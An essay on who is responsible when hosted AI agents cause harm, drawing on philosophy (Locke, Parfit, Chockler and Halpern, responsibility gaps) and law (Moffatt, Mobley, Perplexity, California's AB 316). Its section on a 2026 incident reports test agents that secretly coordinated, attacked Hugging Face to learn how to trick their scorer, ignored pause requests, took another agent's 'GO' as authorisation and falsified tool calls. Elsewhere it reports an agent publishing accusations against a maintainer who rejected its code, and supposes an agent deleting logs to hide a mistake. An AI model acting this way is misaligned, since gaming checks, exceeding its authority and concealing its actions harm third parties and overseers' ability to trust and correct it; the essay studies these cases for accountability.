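A company that does wrong is also easy to find later, because it usually keeps its name and records. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, the philosopher John Locke argued that the idea of a person exists largely so that we can find wrongdoers later. He called "person" a "forensic term, appropriating actions and their merit", meaning that it is used in courts and in deciding reward and punishment. For Locke, a person is a thinking being that can be aware of its past actions as its own. If a prince's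 consciousness moved into a cobbler's body, the resulting person would look like the cobbler but be responsible only for what the prince had done.

Locke's theory doesn't require a person to keep the same body, which seems to help the case for hosted agents. But he said the term "person" applies only to intelligent agents capable of a law, and of happiness and misery. If the reservations agent can't be happy or miserable, it isn't a person in his sense, however good its memory is. His test is still useful for working out what would follow if some agent did qualify.

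Suppose one copy of the agent reads the warning about group bookings, ignores it and cancels a school trip. The firm then duplicates the session, so that two threads contain the same record of the decision. By Locke's test, each thread is the agent that cancelled the trip, although the threads are now separate and there was only one wrong. Parfit's relation R fits this case better than identity does. Both threads should explain the cancellation and help to put it right, but nobody should count it as two offences. A third copy that branched off before the cancellation is not responsible for it, even if it would have done the same.

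Suppose somebody deletes the session and its memory files. Locke thought that someone with no consciousness of an action isn't the person who did it. He still defended courts for punishing people for what they did while drunk, even if they say they can't remember it, because a court can't tell real forgetting from pretence. His reason doesn't apply to a hosted agent if the provider's records prove the deletion, so Locke would have to excuse the agent.

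Many people would resist that conclusion in a human case. A clerk who loses all memory of a fraud after a fall still seems to owe the victims something. The clerk's character may also be unchanged, like the weights and instructions that led to the cancelled trip. The firm should still correct the weights and instructions, but after the deletion there may be no continuing thread left to blame. If the firm ordered the deletion, it should answer for destroying the record as well as for the cancellation. If the agent deleted the files to hide its mistake, it shouldn't benefit from doing so, any more than someone who drinks to forget should.

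In the last case, the thread continues on a new model, which finds "I cancelled the school trip" in its log. Reading that entry isn't the same as remembering the cancellation. Locke himself saw that a mind might seem to remember something it never did, and he trusted in God's goodness to prevent undeserved punishment. A provider could easily cause this error by loading one agent's log into another, so a first-person record can't be enough for blame.

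The new model is more like an official who takes over from another. She has to answer letters about her predecessor's mistakes and correct those mistakes, but she doesn't deserve blame for them. The new model should likewise explain the cancellation as well as it can and keep any promise to rebook the children. If either model deserves blame, the old one does. In all three cases, the travel firm also continues to exist and should answer to the school, whatever happens to the agent.

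Compaction raises a similar problem without anyone deliberately changing the agent. Thomas Reid imagined a boy who is flogged for robbing an orchard. He becomes an officer who remembers the flogging, and later a general who remembers being the officer but has forgotten the flogging. By Locke's test, the general is the same person as the officer, and the officer is the same person as the boy, but the general isn't the same person as the boy. An agent that works from summaries of summaries is often in the general's position. If overlapping chains of memory are enough, as in Parfit's account of continuity, the agent can be answerable for a cancellation that its current context no longer mentions. An observer may need the full log to establish this.

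### Giving an account

Finding the thread that cancelled the school trip helps the school only if someone can find out why the thread cancelled it. In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) ask what software would need to take part in accountability itself, beyond having people monitor it. They adopt a three-phase description of accountability, in which the agent gives an account, the other party questions it, and that party then reaches a judgment, which may include a remedy.

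In a hypothetical earthquake, a supply robot arrives hours late. A human operator asks why it didn't take a more direct route. It replies that a rescue robot was in the way, and that an obstacle missing from its map then blocked the new route. The operator asks why it didn't request a fresh aerial map. It answers that its rules allowed this only if the existing map was at least a day old, and its map was two hours old. The operator lowers the limit to one hour. Later, several drones fail because the operator decided to postpone maintenance, and a supervisor questions the operator about that.

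The robot in this story doesn't need to feel sorry, but its account has to be true. Cranefield and Oren say that an accountable agent must record the relevant facts at each decision, the options it considered, its justification and the result. A session log contains some of this, including what the reservations agent read and did and any reasons it wrote down. But the log doesn't show whether those reasons caused the cancellation, and Cranefield and Oren list the soundness of accounts as an unsolved problem. They discuss language models mainly as advisers and did not test whether such models can explain their own actions truthfully.

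Human explanations are unreliable too. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported that shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings tended to prefer the pair on the far right, but said they chose it for its quality. So it would be unfair to require an agent to know every cause of its actions. An agent's explanation is also easier to check than a person's in one respect. If the agent says it cancelled the school trip because two bookings had the same surname, the firm can restore the session, change one surname and see how often the agent still cancels. This tests the explanation without relying on the agent's honesty, but it requires the old model and a complete log.

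An agent that truthfully explains its actions may still not be morally responsible for them. In March 2026, the bioethicist and intensive care doctor Adam Schiavi argued in Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem* that an AI agent can't really apologise, ask for forgiveness, repair the damage or bear a sanction. His example is an agent that submitted code to Matplotlib, a programming library. When a volunteer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected the code, the agent researched him and published a post accusing him of prejudice. The person responsible for the agent later contacted Shambaugh anonymously and said that it had acted on its own with little oversight.

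Schiavi compares this with medicine, where a doctor may make a justified decision and still feel responsible for the harm it caused. He calls this lingering sense of responsibility the moral remainder. In his view, an agent can produce words of regret but can't carry this remainder, so calling it a moral person would let people avoid their own responsibility.

A hosted agent can do some of the things on Schiavi's list but may never do others. It can repair some damage. The reservations agent could rebook the school trip, and the Matplotlib agent could have withdrawn its post. Apologising is harder because an apology includes a commitment to behave differently, and an agent whose session is about to end can't keep that commitment unless it is passed on to later sessions, for example in a memory file that nobody deletes. Bearing the remainder, in Schiavi's sense, seems to require feeling, so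 this part of his argument depends on the same premise as Véliz's.

A company apologises without feeling anything itself, and customers often accept the apology if the company pays for the damage and changes how it works. But the apology usually comes from a person who may regret what happened and who will still be there if it happens again. Schiavi wants every agent to have a publicly named person who authorised what it may do and who stays answerable for it, which would give the school someone to phone.

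## What sole responsibility would require

Schiavi's proposal would give the school one person to phone, but that person might not be the only one responsible for the cancelled trip. Whoever trained the agent, let it cancel bookings or approved the batch may share the responsibility. If the agent itself can be responsible, it would also be one responsible party among several, unless something ruled out the others.

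Calling an agent "solely responsible" for a harm can mean that it was the only cause, the only party at fault, or the only party that has to pay. Suppose a clerk at a travel firm cancels a customer's booking out of spite. The cancellation also depended on the firm issuing a password and the airline's system accepting the command, so the clerk isn't the only cause. The clerk may still be the only party at fault, if the firm trained its staff properly and had no warning. Even then, the customer may be able to claim from the firm as well, because the law often makes employers liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work.

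No human is ever the only cause of a harm, and employees are often not the only ones who have to pay for it. Failing these two tests therefore wouldn't distinguish a hosted agent from the clerk. People are sometimes the only party at fault, but even that depends on what others did. If a second clerk with the same abilities and the same spite cancels a booking with a manager's encouragement, the clerk and the manager share the fault. So sole responsibility isn't a trait of an agent, as having a body is, and it is a doubtful test of whether an agent is like a human.

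### How much one act mattered

An act can be one cause among many and still matter more than the rest. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, offer a way to measure this. An act decides an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. If an act was a cause but did not decide the outcome, one can count the other things that would have had to be different before it did. Let k be the smallest number of such changes. The act's degree of responsibility is then

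1/(k + 1)

and an act that wasn't a cause at all scores 0.

Their main example is an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets six votes to five, any of the six could have reversed the result by switching, so k is 0 and each of them scores 1. If the winner gets all 11 votes, five other people would have to switch before one person's vote could decide the result, so each voter scores 1/6. In a vote of 1,001 to 0, each voter scores 1/501.

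In the travel firm's case, suppose the Garcia booking disappeared because the firm gave the agent permission, the employee approved the batch and one copy sent the command. If any one of these had been missing, the booking would have survived, so the firm, the employee and the copy each score 1. A score of 1 means only that the act was necessary, and several acts can be necessary for the same outcome. The scores also don't have to add up to 1; in the six-to-five vote they add up to 6. The copy would be the only cause if everyone else scored 0, but the firm and the employee do not.

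Now suppose that, because of a mistake in dividing the list, all three copies sent the command for the Garcia booking at the same moment, and any one command would have been enough. Two commands would have to be removed before the outcome depended on the third, so each copy scores 1/3. The firm's permission and the employee's approval were still necessary, so each still scores 1. Anyone who counts agents by model would treat the three copies as one agent, which scores 1 because its action was necessary, even though the events in the data centre are the same.

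Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. A lone voter who elects someone by one vote to nil scores 1, and so does each of the 100 who win by 100 to 99, although any of those 100 could fairly protest that they weren't the only one. Halpern was working on an alternative that uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a total among contributors. It lines up the parties in every possible order, adds them one by one, and notes whose arrival completes what the outcome needs. A party's share is the fraction of orders in which it is the one. These shares do add up to 1:

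| | Firm | Employee | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility, one copy acts | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Degree of responsibility, three copies act at once | 1 | 1 | 1/3 for each copy |
| Shapley value, one copy acts | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Shapley value, three copies act at once | 9/20 | 9/20 | 1/30 for each copy |

The three copies together have a share of only 1/10, because a copy makes the difference only when the permission and approval are in place and neither of the other copies' commands is in place. Counting the copies as one agent raises that share to 1/3. A firm that wanted to shift responsibility onto its agent would therefore have a reason to count one agent, while a developer defending its model would have a reason to count three.

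The score also depends on timing. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's hits first. Billy's would have broken the bottle if Suzy had missed, but his throw scores 0 because it didn't cause the breakage. Likewise, if one copy's command reached the airline a moment before the other two, the slower copies would score 0. They behaved no better than the fastest, so the score is a poor guide to fault. Chockler and Halpern think a court would probably hold Billy partly responsible as well.

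All these numbers depend on which factors the analyst includes. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) gives the example of a man with lung cancer, where an analyst who has no variable for smoking can't identify it as a cause. Similarly, a firm could make its agent look like the only cause by leaving its own permission out of the analysis. Halpern regards this dependence as an advantage because it makes people argue openly about which description of the case is right.

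### What each party expected

Someone can cause harm without being to blame for it. Chockler and Halpern imagine a firing squad of ten marksmen in which only one has live bullets and nobody knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. But before they fired, each had a one-in-ten chance of being the killer, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

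A party's degree of blame is the average of its degrees of responsibility in the situations it thought possible before it acted, weighted by the probability it gave each one. Suppose the travel firm thought there was a 5 per cent chance that the agent would cancel valid bookings. If the agent did, the firm's permission would have been necessary for the harm, so its degree of responsibility would be 1. If the agent did not, there would be no harm, and the firm's degree of responsibility would be 0. The firm's degree of blame is therefore 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0, or 0.05.

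Blame is calculated separately for the firm and the employee, so if the employee also expected a 5 per cent chance of error, each gets 0.05. The remaining 0.95 does not pass to the agent or anyone else.

A party could get a low score just by being ignorant, which would be unfair to its victims. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's degree of blame is 0 if it is based on what the doctor believed. A lawyer could argue that it should be high because the danger was well documented and the doctor should have checked the patient's blood pressure. The firm and its employee can also be judged by what they should have known. If the provider's documentation warned that one long list in five produces wrong cancellations, the firm should have expected a 20 per cent chance and scores 0.20.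 The employee scores close to 1 because reading the batch would have revealed most of the errors.

A policy can also score high even when each job under it scores low. If the firm runs the same job every week, and each run independently has a 5 per cent chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one bad batch in a year is about 93 per cent. The higher figure is the fairer one because the firm chose to let the agent do this work all year.

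Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions and alternatives out of their definition. A firm that accepts a 5 per cent risk to get refunds to stranded travellers sooner scores the same as one that accepts it to save the cost of a phone call. So the measure can show that the agent isn't solely responsible, but not who was at fault.

### Harms with nobody to blame

If the firm, the employee and the developer all had good reason to think an error very unlikely, they each get a low score for blame, even though 40 travellers are stranded. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which no one seems to meet the conditions of responsibility.

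Andreas Matthias introduced the idea of a "responsibility gap" in a 2004 article about machines that learn. Normally a machine's operator answers for how they use it and its maker answers for defects. But a machine that keeps learning changes the rules it follows, and Matthias argued that neither the maker nor the operator can then predict its behaviour well enough to be responsible for it. His argument fits hosted agents only loosely, because their weights stay fixed while they work. The agents are hard to predict for other reasons, such as random sampling and the unvetted text they read. A firm can limit both problems by testing the agent many times and restricting what it may do.

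Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. If such a weapon decided to bomb surrendering soldiers, its programmers could say that they had warned the army about the weapon's limitations, and the commanding officer could say that the weapon had chosen the target. Sparrow thought nobody could meaningfully punish the weapon, so he didn't conclude that it was solely responsible. He argued that armies shouldn't use weapons if no one can fairly be held responsible for what they do.

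Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci later divided the problem into four gaps, which *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) lists as gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. At the travel firm, there would be a gap in culpability if nobody deserved blame for the cancellations, and a gap in moral accountability if nobody involved could understand and explain them. There would be a gap in public accountability if a government office used the agent and citizens couldn't get an explanation of its decisions. Active responsibility is about preventing harm, so there would be a gap if nobody at the firm realised it was their job to check the batches. Only with a gap in culpability would anyone be tempted to blame the agent. Clearer explanations and job descriptions would do much to close the other three.

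Some philosophers think the worry is exaggerated. Daniel Tigard denies that there is a gap and emphasises responsibility for putting things right in future. Peter Königs accepts that sometimes nobody may be responsible but questions whether this is a problem. If nobody deserves blame, it isn't clear what is lost when nobody is blamed. The travellers still need their money back, but the firm or an insurer can refund them even if nobody is at fault.

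Königs's point is strong where everyone took reasonable care, but less reassuring where companies arrange their work so that nobody knows enough to be at fault. In any case, the 40 cancellations aren't a clear example of a responsibility gap, because an employee had the list and approved it without reading it.

### From no controller to one culprit

People who worry about gaps may be tempted to argue that no human controlled the action, that somebody must be responsible for it, and that the agent alone is therefore responsible.

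"No human controlled it" usually means nobody controlled the agent at the moment it acted. People are often responsible for losing control or for choosing not to have it. A drunk driver who can't steer is still to blame for getting into the car. The travel firm had decided before the job began what the agent could do, and the employee could have stopped the batch.

To be solely responsible for an action, the agent must itself meet the conditions of responsibility, such as knowing what it is doing and responding to moral reasons. Showing that no human had any control would not be enough, because damage can have a cause without anyone being responsible for it, as when an earthquake destroys a house.

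Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, treats AI agents as responsible for their own choices, but not solely responsible. Burgess uses promise theory, an account of how independent agents cooperate, in which an agent can make promises only on its own behalf and whoever receives a request decides whether to act on it. Burgess therefore holds the model responsible for what it recommends and the software around it responsible for carrying the recommendation out. But Burgess also gives the agent's owner "ultimate" responsibility and the end user "final" responsibility for using the system at all. Burgess writes that an investigation might find a single culprit, but will more likely have to weigh several parties' roles.

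This is right about the likely result, but the rule about receivers is too lenient on the sender. If the firm gave its agent a falsified list of duplicates, the firm would be to blame for the cancellations even if the agent could have refused. It is also odd to credit the harness with a choice, since it runs whatever tool calls its settings allow, and the choice that matters belongs to whoever wrote those settings.

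### The person nearest the machine

The opposite mistake is to put all the blame on a human who had little control. Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

A crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 fits this description in part. An Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The safety operator at the wheel was looking away from the road while her phone streamed a television show. US safety investigators found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before impact. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber hadn't designed it to expect people to cross there. Uber had also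 disabled the manufacturer's own emergency braking while its software drove, and had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

The investigators named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. They also criticised Uber's safety procedures and its supervision of operators, who tend to stop paying attention when a machine does nearly all the work. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

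The operator was at fault, because watching the road was her job and she could have done it. But she was far from the only cause, and the investigators' findings suggest that she wasn't the only one at fault. She was the only person a criminal court punished, but that doesn't show she was solely responsible, because others can be at fault without being punished.

The employee who approved the 40 cancellations could be in a similar position. If the firm gave the employee an afternoon to check 60 bookings, the employee deserves a good deal of blame for not reading them. If it gave the employee two minutes to check 6,000, the approval was a formality, and the firm had arranged for an employee to be named as responsible for any mistake. Both approvals score 1 for degree of responsibility, since the agent couldn't have gone ahead without them, but whether the employee was at fault depends on how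 much time, information and authority they had.

### A limit on dividing responsibility

Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that sometimes responsibility can't be divided up fairly at all. They prove a theorem about a mathematical model in which people and AI agents work together, and each party receives a share of responsibility for the outcome. They set four conditions, or axioms, for a legitimate division:

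- Attributability: a party can have a share only if its action affected the chance of the outcome.
- Foreseeability bound: a party's share can't be larger than the probability with which it could foresee the outcome, given what it did and knew.
- Non-vacuity: at least one party's share must reach some minimum.
- Completeness: the shares must add up to 1.

The theorem applies only when at least one human and one AI agent belong to a feedback cycle, in which each party's output influences the next party and the last influences the first. For example, an agent and an employee form a two-party cycle if the agent adapts to the employee's corrections and the employee adapts to the agent's suggestions. If influence runs only one way, responsibility can always be divided, however autonomous the agents are.

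Tibebu and Shemtaga measure an agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. One is how often it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and the other is how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. Let Λ be the lowest such product among the AI agents in the cycles, and let |C_min| be the number of parties in the smallest cycle. Because everyone in that cycle has to predict an agent they can't fully predict, nobody can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ. By the foreseeability bound, that is also the largest share anyone can have. All the shares together can't exceed |C_min| × (1 − Λ), so they can reach 1 only if

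Λ ≤ 1 − 1/|C_min|

This threshold, the Accountability Horizon, is 0.5 for a cycle of two parties, 0.75 for four and 0.9 for ten. If four parties form a cycle and Λ is 0.8, each can take at most 0.2 of the responsibility. Together they can take 0.8, which leaves 0.2 that nobody takes. Better audits don't help unless they also make the agent less autonomous, for example by making its beliefs easier to predict.

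The theorem doesn't support the idea that an agent could be solely responsible. The unassigned 0.2 doesn't go to the AI agents, because they are parties to the division and have already reached their limit. A party could have the whole share only if it foresaw the outcome with certainty, which nobody in the cycle can do if Λ is even slightly above 0. On these axioms, as Λ rises, sole responsibility becomes impossible well before complete division does.

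The foreseeability bound is the most doubtful axiom because it gives implausible results even without AI. Suppose a driver looks at a phone, knowing that this carries a 5 per cent risk of a crash, and hits someone. Most people would hold the driver fully responsible, but the bound limits the driver's share to 0.05. If nobody else was involved, the other 0.95 is unassigned. Tibebu and Shemtaga avoid this result below the threshold by assuming that the contributors' chances of foreseeing the outcome always add up to at least 1, but here the total is only 0.05. The probability of harm can help measure how careless someone was, but it is a poor upper limit on their share of the responsibility.

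Completeness is a fair requirement for compensation. The travellers lost all their money, so a scheme that returned only four-fifths of it would be inadequate. Completeness is a much less fair requirement for blame, because some harm is bad luck, and assigning all the blame every time will sometimes mean blaming people who don't deserve it. Even full compensation doesn't legally require shares that add up to 1. Chockler and Halpern explain that under the American doctrine of joint and several liability, if Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit a $100 bottle together and Billy is broke, its owner can recover the full $100 from Suzy.

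Tibebu and Shemtaga consider a weaker demand, that the shares add up to at least some fraction γ. The threshold becomes 1 − γ/|C_min|, so for four parties who together need to account for only 80 per cent of the responsibility, it rises from 0.75 to 0.8. They accept that choosing γ is a moral question, not a mathematical one. They also note that the impossibility disappears if a group can be responsible as a whole without each member having a causal share.

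Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest using records of what people approved and rejected to estimate how far an agent acts outside human approval. In the travel firm's case, this estimate would be misleading if an employee approved every batch without reading it. The agent would appear to have almost no autonomy, and the firm would fall below the threshold, even though the agent chose every cancellation.

Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the theorem on 3,000 computer-generated systems, each with five humans and five AI agents linked at random. Responsibility was left over in every system above the threshold that had a feedback cycle, and in none below it. They note that this confirms the model is consistent, not that it describes real systems. The hospital and trading examples in their paper also use invented figures, which put the trading system at 0.621, just below its threshold of 0.667. No one has measured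 these quantities in a working company.

### Seven hundred agents at once

A real case from July 2026 involved far more agents than the travel firm's three. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents were meant to work separately, but METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

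Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way. They wanted to trick the program that would score them, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this program worked. They believed it would check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI's version did not.

No single agent did all this. One agent became a coordinator and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all the work assignments on the message board. Other agents passed on parts of its assignments. Of 30 agents METR sampled at random, nine had at some point received work that could be traced back to the coordinator. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. METR believes the group achieved things that one agent of similar ability probably couldn't have, even with a long time to work.

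Chockler and Halpern's measure would give these agents very different scores. If hundreds of them could have carried out some step equally well, each is like a voter in a landslide and scores close to 0. An agent whose discovery nobody else would have made scores 1 for everything that depended on it. It would be hard to tell which agents were in that position, since others were searching for the same things. The measure shows how replaceable each agent was, but being replaceable doesn't excuse an agent for taking part. If it did, hundreds of participants would escape responsibility because there were so many of them.

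Counting agents by model instead of by thread would leave only two candidates for sole responsibility. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were instances of one internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes agents that judged the attack unethical and refused to take part. If the model is the agent, the same agent may have both carried out the attack and refused to take part in it. It makes more sense to judge each thread's conduct separately.

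The threads also influenced one another. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped because it recognised that its instructions didn't cover attacking Hugging Face. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. A clerk who broke into a rival's office because a colleague said "go" would share the blame with that colleague, who had no authority to permit it. If agents like these can be at fault, these two would share the fault too.

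Perhaps the whole group could be one responsible agent, as List and Pettit think a company can. It had a division of labour and conventions for pausing or vetoing work. But its members also ignored requests to pause and got in each other's way, and unlike a company with a board, it had no settled procedure for making decisions as a group.

METR's figures are estimates, and its account of the agents' motives is less certain than its account of what they did. The transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators also found that at least 7 per cent of the transcripts contained tool calls that the agents had falsified, though the cases they found were small tests.

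OpenAI accurately calls the attack an example of "dangerous actions that no human directed", but its own account doesn't support the conclusion that the agents alone were responsible. Training had rewarded similar cheating. OpenAI ran the tests with weaker safeguards than its public products have, and without the monitoring system it already used elsewhere. It estimates that the current version of that system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. One of its teams had noticed agents using a message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in July didn't know how significant this was. If addressing any of these things would have prevented the attack, the agents weren't its only cause. If OpenAI was careless about any of them, it was at least partly at fault, even if an AI agent can be at fault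 too.

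## Who answers for a hosted agent under present law

A court can decide who pays for the attack on Hugging Face without deciding whether any of the 700 agents was at fault. Only a legal person can be liable. A legal person is anything the law allows to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued, which includes human beings and companies but not software. If a stranded traveller tried to sue the reservations agent, no court would accept the claim, and the agent would have no money to pay damages.

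Lawyers also use the word "agent" more narrowly than engineers do. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, a principal must agree that an agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent must agree to do so. The travel firm consented when it switched the system on. The reservations agent can produce the words "I agree", but it has no legal duties for the firm to enforce. According to the law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), the Restatement classes a computer program as an instrument of the person using it.

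An employer can sometimes avoid paying for harm that an employee caused while pursuing private business. The travel firm can't use that defense for a tool, because a tool has no private business.

### From the forty cancellations to a company

Lawyers writing on the legal news site Mondaq still expect American courts to borrow from agency law and ask whether the company that deployed an AI agent authorised what it did. The company can give actual authority expressly, through instructions or settings, or by implication. The travel firm could argue that it authorised the agent to cancel only duplicates and that the 40 bookings weren't duplicates, but its employee approved the batch. Even without that approval, the firm might have given implied authority by letting the agent cancel similar bookings for months.

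Apparent authority depends on what the principal's conduct could reasonably lead an outsider to believe. The airline received the 40 commands through the firm's account, so it had good reason to think the firm wanted the seats cancelled. The firm would struggle to make the airline restore them free of charge. Ratification applies when a principal later knowingly accepts the benefits of an act it never authorised. If the airline refunded the 40 fares and the firm kept the money after learning of the mistake, a court could treat the firm as having authorised the cancellations.

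Negligence doesn't require authority. A party is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care and somebody suffers as a result. The travellers could argue that the firm should have tested the agent on families with the same surname, capped the number of cancellations in a batch, or given the employee enough time to read the list. What counts as reasonable will change as companies learn more about these systems, so a firm that lets an agent act freely today may look careless by the standards of a few years later.

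Product liability law can hold the developer or vendor responsible. A product's design can be defective if a safer one was feasible, such as a version of the agent that asks for confirmation before cancelling a group booking. A vendor can also be liable for failing to warn customers of a risk, such as the agent losing early instructions during a long job. Courts developed these rules for physical goods and are still deciding how far they apply to software. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims against a chatbot company to proceed. Florida's attorney general has since sued OpenAI for negligence and strict liability, among other claims, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. The 40 travellers might struggle to win a product liability claim, because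 American courts often reject such claims for purely financial losses.

Their easiest claim is probably for breach of contract. If the firm sold them a trip and promised to look after the booking, it broke that promise whether a person or the agent sent the command. Contract law can also bind the firm to the agent's later dealings. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a contract for its user even if no human reviewed the deal. If the agent rebooks a family on a more expensive flight, the firm will probably have to pay for it.

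### Three decisions

Air Canada denied responsibility for its chatbot's answer in a small claims case. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket being issued, even if they had already travelled, but linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two tickets for C$1,630.36, applied in time, and got no refund.

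The case went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, where the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, said this amounted to calling the chatbot "a separate legal entity", and found the argument remarkable. Later accounts often attribute the phrase to Air Canada. Rivers held that the chatbot is just part of the airline's website, and that customers needn't check one part of a website against another. The rest was an ordinary case of negligent misrepresentation, because the airline owed Moffatt reasonable care, its chatbot gave a misleading answer, and Moffatt reasonably relied on that answer and lost money. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

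Rivers decided this without any evidence about how the chatbot worked, because the airline supplied none. The ruling shows how little a customer may need to prove about a chatbot when suing the company that deployed it, though a Canadian small claims decision doesn't bind American courts.

The second case is about the company that makes the software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the hiring platform Workday and every employer turned him down. One rejection came at 1.50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday, which replied that it only sold software. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California allowed the main federal claims to proceed because American discrimination statutes define an "employer" to include an employer's agents. If employers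 had handed Workday the job of rejecting candidates, as Mobley alleged, Workday could be liable as their agent.

The agent in that ruling is the company, although some legal summaries give the impression that it is the software. To show the limits of treating a vendor as an agent, Lin gave the example of an employer who uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and remove everyone over 40. The spreadsheet's maker wouldn't be the employer's agent, because its program plays no part in deciding whom to hire. So a more capable tool can increase its vendor's exposure to liability without making the tool itself liable.

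Lin also tested Workday's position with a hypothetical that closely resembles a responsibility gap. Suppose a vendor secretly designs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers using it don't know, so they can't be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor can't be liable either, nobody is. Lin thought Congress had already closed this gap by making employers' agents liable as well as employers.

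The judge ruled only that Mobley's allegations, if true, could support a claim, and she dismissed his claims that Workday had discriminated intentionally. Mondaq's *Why AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Are More Dangerous To Employers* reports that the court provisionally let applicants over 40 join the case as a group in May 2025, and that in March 2026 it rejected Workday's argument that the federal age discrimination statute doesn't protect job applicants. More than 15,000 people have joined. On 10 November 2026 Workday, calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", asked the court to break up that group and refuse a much larger one, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

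The third case depended on where an agent's work happens. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop for its user. The browser runs on the user's computer. When the user asks for something from Amazon, the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Amazon, which had told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the store, sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. A trial judge ordered Perplexity to stop.

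In August 2026 a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, lifted that order. The Act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and "whoever" means a person or an organisation. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, wrote for the court that the assistant, however advanced, is a tool and not a person. Somebody else must therefore have accessed Amazon's computers, and on the evidence so far it was the user. Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The court also worried that Amazon's reading of the Act could make ordinary shoppers accomplices to a crime.

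A court might rule differently on a fully hosted agent. If the browser ran in Perplexity's data centre, the company's machines would be contacting Amazon's. Smith left open whether a company with more control over its assistant could be the one gaining access. So the location of the hardware can matter legally, but only because it helps to show which person or company acted. The court said it wasn't deciding whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, such as for negligence, and the case continues in the trial court.

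### The defence that California removed

Under California's AB 316, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The statute took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code. If the 40 travellers sued the travel firm in California, the firm could not defend itself by saying that the agent chose the bookings on its own.

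The firm could still make other arguments. On causation, it could argue that the agent asked the airline to cancel one leg of a trip and the airline's system cancelled both. It could argue that nobody could have foreseen the mistake. It could also present evidence that the developer knew of the fault and hid it, because AB 316 preserves arguments about the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". A firm might try to name its agent as that entity, but a court that accepted this would be allowing the defence the statute forbids. The travellers would still have to prove their case, since the statute doesn't make anyone automatically liable.

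Arguing that the harm was unforeseeable is the most likely way around the ban. The same facts may support both the banned defense, "the agent acted on its own", and the permitted one, "we couldn't have known what it would do", which sounds more convincing the less predictable the agent is. But usually only the general kind of harm has to be foreseeable. A firm that knows its agent sometimes misreads bookings can foresee wrong cancellations, even if it can't foresee that the Garcias' booking will be among them. The statute is therefore most effective against firms whose agents make familiar mistakes, and less effective when an agent does something nobody had seen before.

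### California's suit and a bill in Congress

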